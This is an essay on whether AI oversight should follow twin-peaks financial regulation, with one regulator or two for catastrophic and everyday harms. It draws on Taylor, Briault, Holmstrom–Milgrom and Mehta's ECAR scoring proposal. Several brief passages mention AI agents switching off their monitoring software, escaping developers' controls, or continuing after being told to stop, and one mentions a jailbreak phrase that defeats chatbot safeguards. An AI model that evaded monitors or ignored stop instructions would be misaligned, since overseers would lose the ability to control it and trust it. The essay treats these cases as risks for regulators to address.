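# Twin-peaks financial regulation as a model for AI oversight: one regulator or two for catastrophic and everyday harms

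## What twin-peaks financial regulation is and where it came from

Twin-peaks regulation divides the oversight of banks, insurers and investment firms between two agencies with different objectives. One agency keeps firms solvent and the financial system stable. The other makes sure that firms deal honestly with their customers and behave properly in markets. Michael Taylor, a former policy adviser at the Bank of England, set out the idea under that name in a 1995 pamphlet, and Australia put it into practice in 1998. In *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks*, Godwin and Schmulow count five more countries that have followed: the Netherlands, Belgium, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Governments must decide whether one body should handle both the disasters that artificial intelligence might cause and the harms it already does to individual people, and finance has nearly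 three decades of experience with an analogous decision.

### One bank, two kinds of rule

Suppose a bank has made £100 million of home loans, using £92 million from depositors and £8 million from its own shareholders. That £8 million is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay £5 million, the shareholders lose most of their stake, but the bank can still repay every depositor in full. If the losses reach £10 million, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is £2 million short of what it owes its depositors. A capital rule requires the bank to fund at least a minimum share of its lending with shareholders' money, and a larger share if the loans are risky.

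This is prudential regulation, the rules and supervision that keep financial firms solvent and able to pay what they owe. Capital is only one of its tools. In a December 1996 lecture, published as the Bank of England's *Financial regulation*, Howard Davies, then the Bank's deputy governor, described others: rules on ready cash, limits on a bank's exposure to any one counterparty, and checks on the health of the whole group a bank belongs to. Prudential regulation doesn't guarantee that banks will never fail. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, wants firms to meet their commitments "under all reasonable circumstances", which allows for some failures. Banks make money by taking risks, so a supervisor who tolerated no failures would have to stop them from lending.

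Now suppose the same bank sells a mortgage at 3 per cent for two years and 8 per cent after that, and its salespeople mention only the first rate. The capital rule does not prevent this. The bank may even look safer for a while, because the higher rate brings in more income. A sales rule stops the practice by requiring the bank to state the later rate before the customer signs and by ensuring the customer has somewhere to complain. Rules on how firms treat customers and behave in markets are called conduct regulation, and consumer protection is a large part of it.

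The two objectives can conflict over a single bank. Taylor gave an example to the journalist Phillip Inman (Inman, in *Regulation Taylor*). A depositor in a struggling bank wants her money back and cares little whether the bank survives, but its collapse might endanger other banks. This is an example of systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one or more firms will spread until it damages the whole system. A British parliamentary committee quoted by Godwin and Schmulow described the opposite conflict, in which customers may do best if the bank stays open but stability may require closing it. A standing instruction either to rescue struggling banks or to close them would therefore not resolve every case. Sometimes the objectives do not conflict. American lenders who mis-sold subprime mortgages before 2008 abused their customers and also filled the financial system with loans that would go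 bad.

### Four ways to divide the work

Governments have organised financial regulators in four main ways, and a firm that takes deposits and also sells life insurance shows the differences well.

- **By type of firm.** The firm is a bank, so the banking regulator supervises all of it, life policies included. A rival that sells the same policy but happens to be an insurance company answers to the insurance regulator. Davies pointed to the drawback, which is that two firms doing identical business can face different rules.
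- **By function.** Each line of business has its own regulator. The policy now comes under the same rules whoever sells it, and fair competition between different kinds of firm is the usual argument for this, as the Bank of Canada's *Financial System Review* (2012) explains. But then, Davies noted, nobody is responsible for deciding how much capital the firm as a whole should hold.
- **Integrated.** One agency supervises the whole firm, for solvency and for sales practices alike. It has no rival agency to quarrel with. It does have two mandates, meaning two sets of objectives that the law tells it to pursue, and must share out its staff and attention between them.
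- **Twin peaks.** A prudential regulator looks at the solvency of the entire firm, and a conduct regulator looks at how the firm sells both its accounts and its policies. The firm has two supervisors, but each of them can see all of it.

Real systems usually mix these approaches. In the mid-1990s, Britain regulated partly by type of firm and partly by function, and Taylor argued against that mixture in his pamphlet.

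### Taylor's plan and the Bank of England's answer

Taylor later described the old British system in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal (2009). The Bank of England supervised banks, and a government department checked that insurers were solvent. Self-regulatory organisations, which are industry-funded bodies that make and enforce rules under government supervision, oversaw the selling of investments. There were five at first and three later. Critics called the result an "alphabet soup".

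Two failures had discredited it, the first in conduct regulation and the second in prudential regulation. Salespeople chasing commission had talked nurses, teachers and coal miners out of their employers' pension schemes and into personal pensions that were often worse. One official estimate put the number of mis-sold pensions as high as 1.5 million, with compensation of some £4 billion. Four bodies investigated, and according to Inman they argued with one another about how to do it. Then in early 1995 Barings, a centuries-old merchant bank, collapsed because a trader in Singapore had made huge unprotected bets on futures exchanges.

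Taylor started from the blurring of boundaries between financial industries. Banks had bought stockbrokers and insurers had opened banks, so the way regulators divided up the industry no longer matched the market. Schmulow (2017), in *Financial Regulatory Governance in South Africa*, lists the conclusions Taylor drew from this. Many firms besides banks could now bring down the financial system. A patchwork of agencies encouraged firms to seek out the most lenient one and agencies to fight over jurisdiction. Somebody needed to oversee each financial conglomerate as a whole. And the right expertise was scarce, so it made little sense for several agencies to compete for it.

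All four arguments support having fewer regulators, but they do not show that the right number is two. Taylor conceded in 2009 that the case for a single regulator had used almost identical reasoning. His separate argument for two is that soundness and consumer protection sometimes conflict, and one would come to dominate inside a single agency. He expected consumer protection to dominate, because politicians hear about it every week but hear about bank failures once in a generation.

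Others have since made the point in terms of culture. The economist David Llewellyn, whom Godwin and Schmulow quote, doubted that one regulator could house two "fundamentally different approaches and cultures". A House of Lords committee argued in 2009 that lawyers often handle conduct supervision while economists largely handle prudential supervision, and that whichever profession ran a joint agency would weaken the other's side of it. This claim is about how organisations behave, so a country's experience can be evidence for or against it.

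The plan called for two government commissions. A Financial Stability Commission would set capital requirements, limit large exposures and vet senior managers. A Consumer Protection Commission would police advertising and sales and set minimum standards for salespeople. If they clashed, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, would decide. The division between soundness and conduct had some exceptions. As Davies described the scheme, the stability commission would also oversee conduct in wholesale markets, where professionals deal with each other, and the consumer commission would supervise the soundness of small stockbrokers and financial advisers.

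The Bank of England stood to lose its role as bank supervisor and did not like the idea. Its governor, Eddie George, replied that two commissions would still need "close practical co-operation" and that this would be inefficient. Davies's lecture held the fuller case:

- Banks were still unlike other firms. They turn deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice into long-term loans, and they run the payments system, so he saw no need to put every large institution under one prudential roof.
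- A regulator that covered banks and insurers alike would have to write separate rules for each, and would soon become a collection of divisions.
- Neither commission had a clear duty to regulate the markets themselves, which by his count already made three peaks.
- Most firms would face two new regulators, at considerable cost.
- The Bank would lose the close knowledge of individual banks that it drew on when deciding whether to lend to one in trouble.

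Some of these objections have aged badly. In March 2008 the American investment bank Bear Stearns came close to failing. It was not the kind of deposit-taking bank Davies had in mind, but it was too entangled with other firms to be allowed to fail. Australia easily resolved the worry about markets by making its conduct regulator responsible for them. George's objection has held up much better. Every country that adopted twin peaks has had to create ways for its regulators to co-operate, from informal committees to, in Britain, a statutory duty to co-ordinate and a limited power for the prudential regulator to overrule the conduct regulator. Taylor never really denied this drawback. He told Inman that the two commissions could work out ways to co-operate, and he wanted the conflict of interest out in the open even at some loss of efficiency.

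In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government went against both sides' advice and announced a single regulator, which became the Financial Services Authority and took over bank supervision from the Bank of England.

### Australia goes first

Australia's government had meanwhile set up its own inquiry, which the Treasurer announced on 30 May 1996. Chaired by the businessman Stan Wallis, it was asked to review the results of financial deregulation since the early 1980s and recommend how to regulate the system that had emerged (Australian Treasury's *Financial System Inquiry*). The Wallis Inquiry's report of March 1997 ran to almost 800 pages and made 115 recommendations. By September the government had accepted nearly all of them, according to an assessment titled *The Wallis Inquiry*.

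The inquiry's complaint about customer protection was similar to one made in London. Its chapter on the subject, online as the Australian Treasury's *Conduct and Disclosure* (2019), describes three national agencies that divided customer protection by the type of firm selling the product. A unit trust and an investment-linked life policy do much the same thing for a saver, yet they came with substantially different disclosures. The inquiry wanted a single regulator to oversee conduct across all of finance and to police markets and company law.

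Several submitters to the inquiry had asked for a consumer agency with no other duties because they feared that consumer protection would otherwise be given lower priority. The inquiry's members replied that this was more likely to happen if consumer protection shared an agency with prudential regulation, which they considered a functionally different task. They thought market integrity and company law fitted naturally with consumer protection.

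Taylor reached the same conclusion, but he feared that a joint agency would neglect prudential work, while the Australians feared it would neglect consumers. The two fears are compatible if a joint agency neglects whichever job has less political pressure behind it at the time, but each implies a different risk for anyone designing an agency.

The new structure began on 1 July 1998, according to the Council of Financial Regulators' *Regulatory Framework*. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) took over the supervision of banks, insurers and pension funds, replacing eleven separate regulators by Schmulow's count. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) became the conduct regulator. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, stopped supervising individual banks but kept monetary policy, the payments system and a general responsibility for financial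 stability. For that reason, Schmulow (2016), in *Twin Peaks*, suggests that "triple peak" would be more accurate.

### How the model spread

Twin peaks predates the 2008 financial crisis, though people often think it was a response to it. Taylor's pamphlet appeared thirteen years earlier, and Australia and the Netherlands were both already using the model when the crisis began. Australia came through far better than the Netherlands.

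| Country | Start | Prudential regulator | Conduct regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1998 | APRA, outside the central bank | ASIC |
| Netherlands | 2002 | De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank | Authority for the Financial Markets |
| United Kingdom | 2013 | Prudential Regulation Authority, now part of the Bank of England | Financial Conduct Authority |
| South Africa | 2018 | Prudential Authority, a separate legal entity inside the central bank | Financial Sector Conduct Authority |

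The Netherlands reorganised its supervisors by objective in 2002, but its central bank dates the country's twin-peaks model to 2004, when the bank took over the supervisor of insurers and pension funds.

The crisis led more countries to adopt the model. Britain broke up its single regulator, and Belgium, New Zealand and South Africa also moved to two. Most adopters put the prudential regulator in the central bank, contrary to Taylor's recommendation. He had doubted that a central bank would have the expertise to supervise insurers and investment banks, or could offer specialists in those fields much of a career. Godwin and Schmulow consider it significant that no country has abandoned twin peaks. This is some evidence for the model, but perhaps not much, because most adopters had switched only recently when the two wrote, and reorganising regulators is expensive enough that governments put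 up with a mediocre structure for years.

The United States has only part of the model. The Treasury under George W. Bush published a plan for a major reorganisation in March 2008, and the Obama administration followed with a less radical one. In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which resembles a conduct peak for consumer lending and banking, though other agencies kept responsibility for conduct in securities markets. The country has no single prudential peak. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had been responsible for the derivatives arm of the failed insurance group AIG while state officials regulated its insurance company, but it left the other prudential supervisors separate. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation each kept their own share of the banks, a fourth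 agency kept the credit unions, and the states kept the insurers.

### The question for AI

AI raises a similar design problem. Catastrophic AI harms are rare but very large in scale. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands, or developers might lose control of an AI system and be unable to shut it down. Everyday AI harms already affect individuals, such as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a pensioner's savings account, or a hiring program screens out qualified applicants because of their race.

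A government could make one agency responsible for both catastrophic and everyday harms from AI. Or it could set up a systemic AI regulator to prevent catastrophes and a consumer AI regulator to prevent and remedy everyday harms. Taylor's general arguments for simplifying a patchwork of regulators do not help to choose between these options, just as they did not in finance. The choice depends on whether one job would crowd out the other inside a single agency, and whether that would do more damage than the gaps and disputes between two agencies.

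## The case for two AI regulators

The argument for separate AI regulators starts from the claim that catastrophic and everyday harms are different kinds of problem. Taylor Owen, a Canadian professor of media ethics, made this claim to a parliamentary committee in Ottawa on 12 February 2026. Some of the argument comes from economists who study how people with several duties divide their time, and some from AI policy specialists who were mostly answering other questions.

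### Owen's testimony

Owen told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that Canada had no truly independent authority to oversee AI (*Evidence*, 2026). An earlier bill would have created one regulator for a wide range of AI products, much as the European Union had done, but he doubted that Canada or many other countries were still heading that way. He expected several bodies, each suited to the kind of AI it oversaw.

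Owen would put the AI products that people use in daily life under an online-harms regime, a type of law that makes companies assess the risks of their services and be open about them. He said the emergencies the member had in mind involved "a very different set of risks", and he thought the two "need to be treated as fundamentally different". He drew a comparison with systemic risks in health care and finance, which already have their own authorities.

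This is only partial support for two regulators. Owen did not name a body to handle the emergencies. When the member pressed him on superintelligence, he said that some form of emergency blocking might be possible but the subject was outside his expertise. His comparison with health care and finance could equally support leaving catastrophic risks to existing authorities. One agency could also apply two very different sets of rules, so anyone who wants two agencies needs a reason to think that a single one would do part of its work badly.

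### Effort goes where it can be measured

One argument for two regulators comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because pay for results affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

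In a simple version of their model, an employee gives attention *t*₁ to one task and *t*₂ to another. Her employer sees only the results and pays her for them at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂. What she tries to maximise is

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C* is the cost to her of the total effort. An hour tires her equally whichever task she spends it on. If nobody can see the results of the second task, *a*₂ is zero, and she does best by spending every hour on the first. The employer could try to restore the balance by rewarding whatever faint signs of success the second task gives off. But if those signs depend mostly on luck, her pay becomes a lottery, and she will want compensation for the risk. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, which gives her no reason to favour either task.

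Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two workers. The employer should give each task to only one worker, and should put the tasks whose results are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in the other, even if the workers are equally able. Strong rewards for the worker with the easily measured tasks then cannot draw effort away from the other tasks.

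An agency responsible for both kinds of AI harm would have this problem in an extreme form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster each year is 2 per cent under a negligent head and 1 per cent under a diligent one. Halving the risk would be an enormous achievement, but a five-year term would end without a disaster 95.1 per cent of the time under the diligent head and 90.4 per cent of the time under the negligent one. If a legislator thought at the start that the head she had appointed was equally likely to be diligent or negligent, five quiet years should raise her estimate of the chance of diligence only to 51 per cent. She would need about 290 quiet years to be 95 per cent sure. If a disaster did happen, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the head was diligent. A £100,000 bonus for a disaster-free term would not help much either, because diligence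 would raise the head's expected bonus by only about £4,700.

An agency responsible for both catastrophic and everyday harms might receive 1,000 complaints a month about chatbots and voice-cloning fraud. If a diligent head resolves 80 per cent of them on time and a negligent one 70 per cent, a single month's figures will almost always distinguish the two. A head who hopes for a better job later therefore has a reason to assign a spare engineer to complaints rather than to catastrophic risks.

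Public officials rarely earn bonuses, so the teachers' example doesn't transfer directly. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson to suggest that, besides wanting to do the job well, officials are motivated mostly by concern for their careers, image and legacy. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) model these concerns in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. In their model, officials work hard partly to convince outsiders that they are able, and outsiders judge them by results. If an agency has several missions, each result counts for less in that judgement, so an extra hour on any one mission does less for an official's reputation, and total effort falls.

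The problem is worse if outsiders don't know which mission the agency is pursuing, because its leaders can then excuse a poor result on one mission by pointing to another. Tirole also describes "mission substitution", in which an agency that takes on a new job without new money neglects the old one. He thinks this is especially likely if the new job matters to politicians who can influence the leaders' careers. Michael Taylor similarly feared that consumer protection would dominate a single financial regulator.

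This theory does not fully make the case for two agencies, because Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend two workers, who could share an employer. A single AI agency could have a catastrophe division and a consumer division, each under its own deputy. The case for separate agencies depends on the single agency's head, who has one reputation to protect and can move money and staff between the divisions. A law that fixed each division's budget would remove much of that danger, but it would also remove some of the reason for having a single agency.

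Separation also does not make disaster prevention easier to measure. The head of a systemic AI regulator would leave the same uninformative record as the head of a joint one. As Holmstrom and Milgrom note, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks, and separation does only the second. With no complaints to handle, a lazy head might do very little. In *Towards a new architecture for financial stability*, Garicano and Lastra (2010) concluded that a systemic-risk supervisor in finance needs to be more accountable because its output is hard to measure. For AI, that might mean having outside experts inspect the regulator's work while it is under way.

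The twin-peaks model also gives some grounds for caution. As Schmulow describes it, neither regulator leads the other, and each must pursue its own remit single-mindedly. He reports the argument that this makes responsibilities clearer and agencies more accountable, but he considers these benefits likely but not assured. He cites Australia's conduct regulator, which performed badly despite having a clear mission.

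### Staff and secrecy

According to Tirole, Wilson believed that a clear mission gives an agency its own culture and helps it hire specialists. The two AI jobs call for different people. To prevent catastrophes, a regulator needs engineers who can bring out a model's dangerous abilities and security experts who can judge whether a thief could steal the model. To deal with everyday harms, it needs caseworkers, investigators and lawyers who can win in court. In a joint agency, one group would probably end up in charge, and a House of Lords committee expected the same to happen with lawyers and economists in financial regulation.

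A regulator for everyday harms would need some of the same engineers as a regulator for catastrophic ones. To investigate a chatbot for encouraging self-harm, for example, it has to test the model. If these engineers are scarce, the two agencies will bid against each other for them.

A better argument for two regulators is that they would need to handle information differently. A systemic AI regulator would have to keep much of what it learns secret, because a report explaining how a model helped someone design a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. A consumer AI regulator would rely on publicity, because it would need to warn people about a product, name the company and publish rulings so that other firms know what to expect.

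Having two regulators could also make developers more willing to report their own failures. Suppose a company discovers that one of its internal agents has switched off the software meant to monitor it. The company's lawyers will be more willing to let it tell a regulator if that regulator cannot use the report in a consumer lawsuit. A statute could bar the two halves of a joint agency from sharing such reports, but companies would have to trust that the bar would hold, even though the same person would run both halves. Keeping reports secret would, however, give outsiders even less information about a regulator whose success they could already hardly measure.

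### Arguing in public

The two objectives will sometimes conflict. A systemic AI regulator might want developers to keep users' conversations for a year, so that investigators could trace someone who had sought help with a weapon through many small requests. A consumer AI regulator might want the same conversations deleted within a month, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. In a joint agency, the head would decide, and the public might never learn about the conflict. If there were two agencies, each would have to argue its case to someone outside the agency.

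Tirole recalls that he and Mathias Dewatripont argued in another 1999 paper, on advocacy, that it may be better to have government agencies that each press one cause, even though a single agency can settle conflicts more easily. Separate agencies need a referee. Tirole's example is a prime minister who decides between the economy ministry and a ministry that wants to spend, and Taylor gave the job to the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Without a referee, one regulator could order an AI developer to keep its records while the other orders it to destroy them.

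Tirole's 2023 paper also warns that if many bodies pursue the same goal, nobody is really in charge of it, and firms have to guess what each body will demand. He was writing about central banks and competition authorities that take on climate change, so the warning applies less to two agencies with distinct goals. It would apply fully if both AI regulators claimed responsibility for policing, say, a chatbot's advice on poisons.

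### What a systemic AI regulator might do all day

A regulator for catastrophic harms needs a more specific mandate than "prevent catastrophes". Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes one modelled on Basel III, the international bank-capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis. It covers only systemic harms, and only the AI systems that developers run inside their own companies. Mehta chose these systems because the most capable models often run internally first, while most product regulation applies only at release. The design is untested, and Mehta describes its thresholds as illustrative.

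Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report confidentially to a government clearinghouse about dangerous capabilities, signs that a system was escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's goals. Staff would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to a group specializing in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have a plan ready, such as cutting a model off from the network. Staff could also spot patterns that no single developer can see, such as the same trick defeating the safety training of models at two companies within a few weeks.

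The regulator would also score models. Mehta's main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do across the AI sector and beyond if it did not behave as its makers intended:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

- ***C* is compute**, the effective amount of calculation that went into training the model, counted in individual arithmetic operations.
- ***A* is autonomy**, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most autonomous system seen so far in the sector scores 1, and a system that cannot act on its own scores 0.
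- ***R* is reach**, also from 0 to 1. It is the share of users and other systems that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a very powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero. But a company can quickly connect such a model to other systems, so Mehta sets a small minimum for *R* above a certain level of capability to keep regulators from treating the model as harmless.

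His worked example is Model X, an imaginary research agent inside a leading developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code on its own, so *A* is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes into a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so *R* is 0.15. Multiplying the operations by *A* and *R* gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

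The developer has disclosed only part of what Model X can do, so its autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Under Mehta's rule, the regulator would use the upper end of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ instead of the earlier figure. The strictest tier in his example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the incomplete disclosure puts Model X in that tier. The rule is clever because it gives companies a reason to be open that does not depend on the regulator catching them in a lie.

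The last two measures in the assessment are adversarial testing hours and consistency. Testing hours count for less when the testers work for the developer or have limited access to the model. Evaluators have spent 1,680 hours on Model X, which weighting reduces to 588, below the minimum of 1,000. Consistency is how reliably the model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Model X scores 0.62 and needs 0.75.

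Mehta's equivalent of bank capital is a buffer of extra testing, time and restrictions that grows with the risk. The regulator would limit Model X's network access, suspend its connection to the software pipeline until an independent audit, bar the developer from giving it more users or tools, and order more outside testing.

Some requirements would apply to a whole company. Basel III singles out banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and Mehta proposes a similar category for AI, the "Systemically Important AI Institution". It would cover developers whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the whole AI sector because of their models' capabilities, the computing power they control or the number of other businesses that depend on them. Each developer's buffers would grow with its overall footprint, while small projects would face little paperwork.

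The scoring is weak because its scales are relative. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, every existing model's *A* halves. Model X's cautious score then drops to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model leaves the strictest tier although it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers a moving scale appropriate for watching a whole sector and would tighten controls during surges in capability, but one of his main signals of a surge is growth in the same ECAR scores.

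Mehta acknowledges other problems. Developers would have an incentive to lower their scores without lowering the risk, just as banks have made their loans look safer than they are. Nobody can audit capability the way an accountant checks a bank's balance sheet. AI oversight also has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency after the buffers fail. A government could use the reports to spy on developers or to pressure them into helping its intelligence services. His remedies include legal limits on the use of the data and expiry dates, so that the system lapses unless legislators renew it. In the United States, he would start with a voluntary trial run by two existing agencies, neither of which can currently compel developers to report.

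Mehta does not discuss how the proposal affects the case for two regulators. If ECAR tracked danger well, the head of a joint agency could cite falling scores as she does falling complaints, and would have less reason to neglect catastrophes. This would weaken the argument for separation. With a poor measure, however, a systemic AI regulator might improve its scores without reducing the danger.

### What a consumer AI regulator would do

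Canada may soon have something close to the consumer regime Owen described. In June 2026, four months after his testimony, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would enact a Digital Safety Act and create a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Karadeglija's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar children under 16 from social media. Companies behind AI chatbots would have a duty to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026) describes measures to make harmful content less likely and protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

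Parliament had not passed the bill by early December. Geist, a witness at the committee hearings, raised concerns in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) about how many issues the bill leaves to later regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes.

The daily work of such a regulator would be very different from scoring Model X. For example, a mother might complain that a chatbot kept chatting cheerfully after her son mentioned suicide. A caseworker would ask the company for the conversation and its crisis protocol, and an investigator would pose as a distressed teenager to test the protocol. If it failed, the regulator would order the company to fix it, and lawyers would prepare for court in case the company refused. A consumer AI regulator with a wider mandate than the one in the Canadian bill might also investigate the case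 of a pensioner who lost her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice, and try to recover the money. Each month, the regulator could publish how many complaints it received, how long it took to handle them and how much compensation it won.

Complaint figures can also mislead. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her race, she usually never finds out why, so she doesn't complain. A regulator that sets its priorities by complaints will spend its time on chatbots and fraud and very little on hiring discrimination, unless someone orders it to look for such cases. Assigning catastrophic and everyday harms to separate regulators would leave this problem inside the consumer agency.

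## The case for one AI regulator

A company whose chatbot mishandles a conversation with a suicidal teenager may also be training one of the world's most capable models, and the chatbot may run on that model. Two regulators would then ask the same engineers for many of the same test results, and each would need staff who could understand them. The duplication would cost money, but a greater worry is that the agency that hears about everyday failures would not be responsible for preventing catastrophic ones.

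### The argument for Britain's single regulator

When Britain chose a single financial regulator in 1997, it had few examples to follow. The Treasury minister Alistair Darling told Parliament that Sweden was then the only EU or G8 country with one (Hansard, 1997). Clive Briault, an official at the new Financial Services Authority (FSA), explained in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Review* (1998) that a single regulator would give firms one set of principles and one application process, and give their customers one place to complain. In *Revisiting the Rationale for a Single National Financial Services Regulator* (2002), Briault compared the theory with the agency's first three and a half years. He was assessing his own employer, but he was open about what he could not yet show.

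Part of his case, like part of Taylor's, was against a patchwork of agencies. The rest bears on the choice between one and two.

Briault began with cost. The FSA absorbed nine regulatory bodies and replaced their separate offices, computer systems and personnel departments. Its budget fell in real terms in each of the four years to 2001/02, although its responsibilities grew. He warned that the comparison with earlier costs was rough, partly because the Bank of England and a government department had previously paid for some of the work out of larger budgets.

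A single agency could also examine each firm as a whole. One FSA division supervised the 50 or so largest financial groups, usually with one team per group that checked everything from capital to sales practices to staff training. Briault's reason was that prudential and conduct rules depend on the same senior managers and internal controls. Directors who don't know what their bank's salespeople are promising may also be unaware of the risks its traders are taking.

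Briault thought that prudential and conduct regulation rarely conflict, because both protect customers who know less about a firm than the firm does. He gave two exceptions. Compensating one group of customers who were mis-sold products could weaken a firm that others depend on, and publishing bad news about a firm could drive its customers away. Separate regulators can settle such cases, he wrote, but the result may reflect the "balance of power" between them at the time. A single management could weigh both sides against objectives set by law.

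Finally, one body would be accountable when regulation failed. Llewellyn (2006), in *Institutional Structure of Financial Regulation and Supervision*, agreed that a simple structure makes it harder for agencies to "pass the buck", but warned that if a single agency fails at one job, the public may stop trusting it to do the other.

Putting prudential and conduct supervisors in one agency does not guarantee that they will share information, as the FSA's handling of Equitable Life showed. The FSA had inherited the supervision of this life insurer, which closed to new customers in 2000. The Baird report concluded that the insurer's fate was already sealed by then. But the FSA's prudential and conduct supervisors had communicated badly, and they missed some relevant issues or did not follow them up. Briault took this as a reason to integrate the two sides more closely. Llewellyn doubted that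 the divisions of one agency would necessarily co-operate better than separate agencies.

Briault acknowledged that the new arrangements had not yet faced a major financial crisis. One came in 2007, and the government later broke up the FSA.

### What carries over to AI

Of the arguments for a single financial regulator, the savings from merging apply least to AI. Britain had nine bodies to combine, whereas a government setting up AI regulation from scratch would save only the cost of a second headquarters. It might avoid that cost even with two regulators. Llewellyn mentions Ireland and Finland, where separate financial agencies shared a building and services but made their own decisions.

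Scarce expertise is a better reason for having one regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect the scarcest resource in overseeing frontier AI to be people who can test the most capable models in a scientifically valid way. Nguyen was chief AI officer of America's National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the country's standards institute. *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, lists a "locus of AI expertise" among the advantages of a standalone agency.

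Suppose a country can hire only 40 testers. Testing for catastrophic risks takes 30 of them in the month before a major release and 10 in other months, while handling complaints takes 10 all year. A single agency can always meet the demand. Two agencies with 20 testers each cannot, because in the busy month one is ten short while the other has ten to spare. They could lend each other staff, but they would have to agree on whose work could wait. However, the same power to move staff would let the head of a single agency keep testers on complaints for years, which is what supporters of two regulators fear.

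Briault's point about seeing the whole firm depends on how many firms come under both sets of rules. Most financial firms did, and a frontier AI developer would, but a deployer such as a landlord who screens tenants with purchased software would normally face only the rules on everyday harms. Financial regulators also know whom they regulate, because firms need permission to operate. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* asks whether every company that builds an AI system for internal use belongs to the AI market, in which case even the retailer Walmart might count. A single AI regulator could copy the FSA and assign each frontier developer one team to cover both kinds of harm, but also being responsible for catastrophes would help it little in regulating the thousands of deployers.

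Small failures can also warn of large ones. An AI agent might carry on after its user tells it to stop, but only once in every 100,000 tasks. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a month, it will happen about 100 times a month, and if one affected customer in 20 complains, the regulator will receive about five complaints. A caseworker might file them under unwanted purchases, but an engineer worried about losing control of AI systems would want to know at once whether the company's more powerful models did the same.

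Complaints can reveal a danger only if it has a minor version that somebody notices and reports. A person who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen has no reason to complain, and a model used only inside the company that developed it has no customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, held a panel discussion after several AI agents had escaped their developers' controls. Commenting on the event, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's US policy work, said that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. Either a joint regulator or a systemic AI regulator could have those powers, so complaints are a reason to merge only to the extent that they reveal what mandatory reports would miss.

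A single regulator would also help with conflicts over timing. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a popular chatbot drop its safeguards and both encourage self-harm and explain how to make a nerve agent. Parents need a warning, but a detailed one would reveal the phrase to poisoners. A single regulator could order a repair within 48 hours, restrict the product in the meantime and publish the details afterwards. Two agencies could agree on the same plan, but either could undermine it by acting before the other.

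Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, gives a broader reason to keep catastrophic and everyday harms together. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he describes catastrophic risks as being on the same spectrum as the harms that worry other critics of AI, but with smarter models. He wants the two camps to stop fighting and persuade the public together. But his advice is for campaigners, and harms on the same spectrum can still need different regulators.

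### Catastrophes that build up

The argument so far has treated everyday harms as possible warnings of catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that they could also cause it. The paper concerns existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive. This is narrower than catastrophic harm, which includes attacks that kill thousands but from which humanity could recover.

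She distinguishes two routes to such an outcome:

- **Decisive risk** comes from abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or permanent decline. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over computers, factories and power supplies. Each gain makes it more capable and harder to stop.
- **Accumulative risk** comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some further shock causes a collapse that cannot be undone.

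In the first case, one AI system causes damage that spreads almost everywhere. In the second, many AI systems each damage a particular part of society, and the damage to one part makes the others more fragile.

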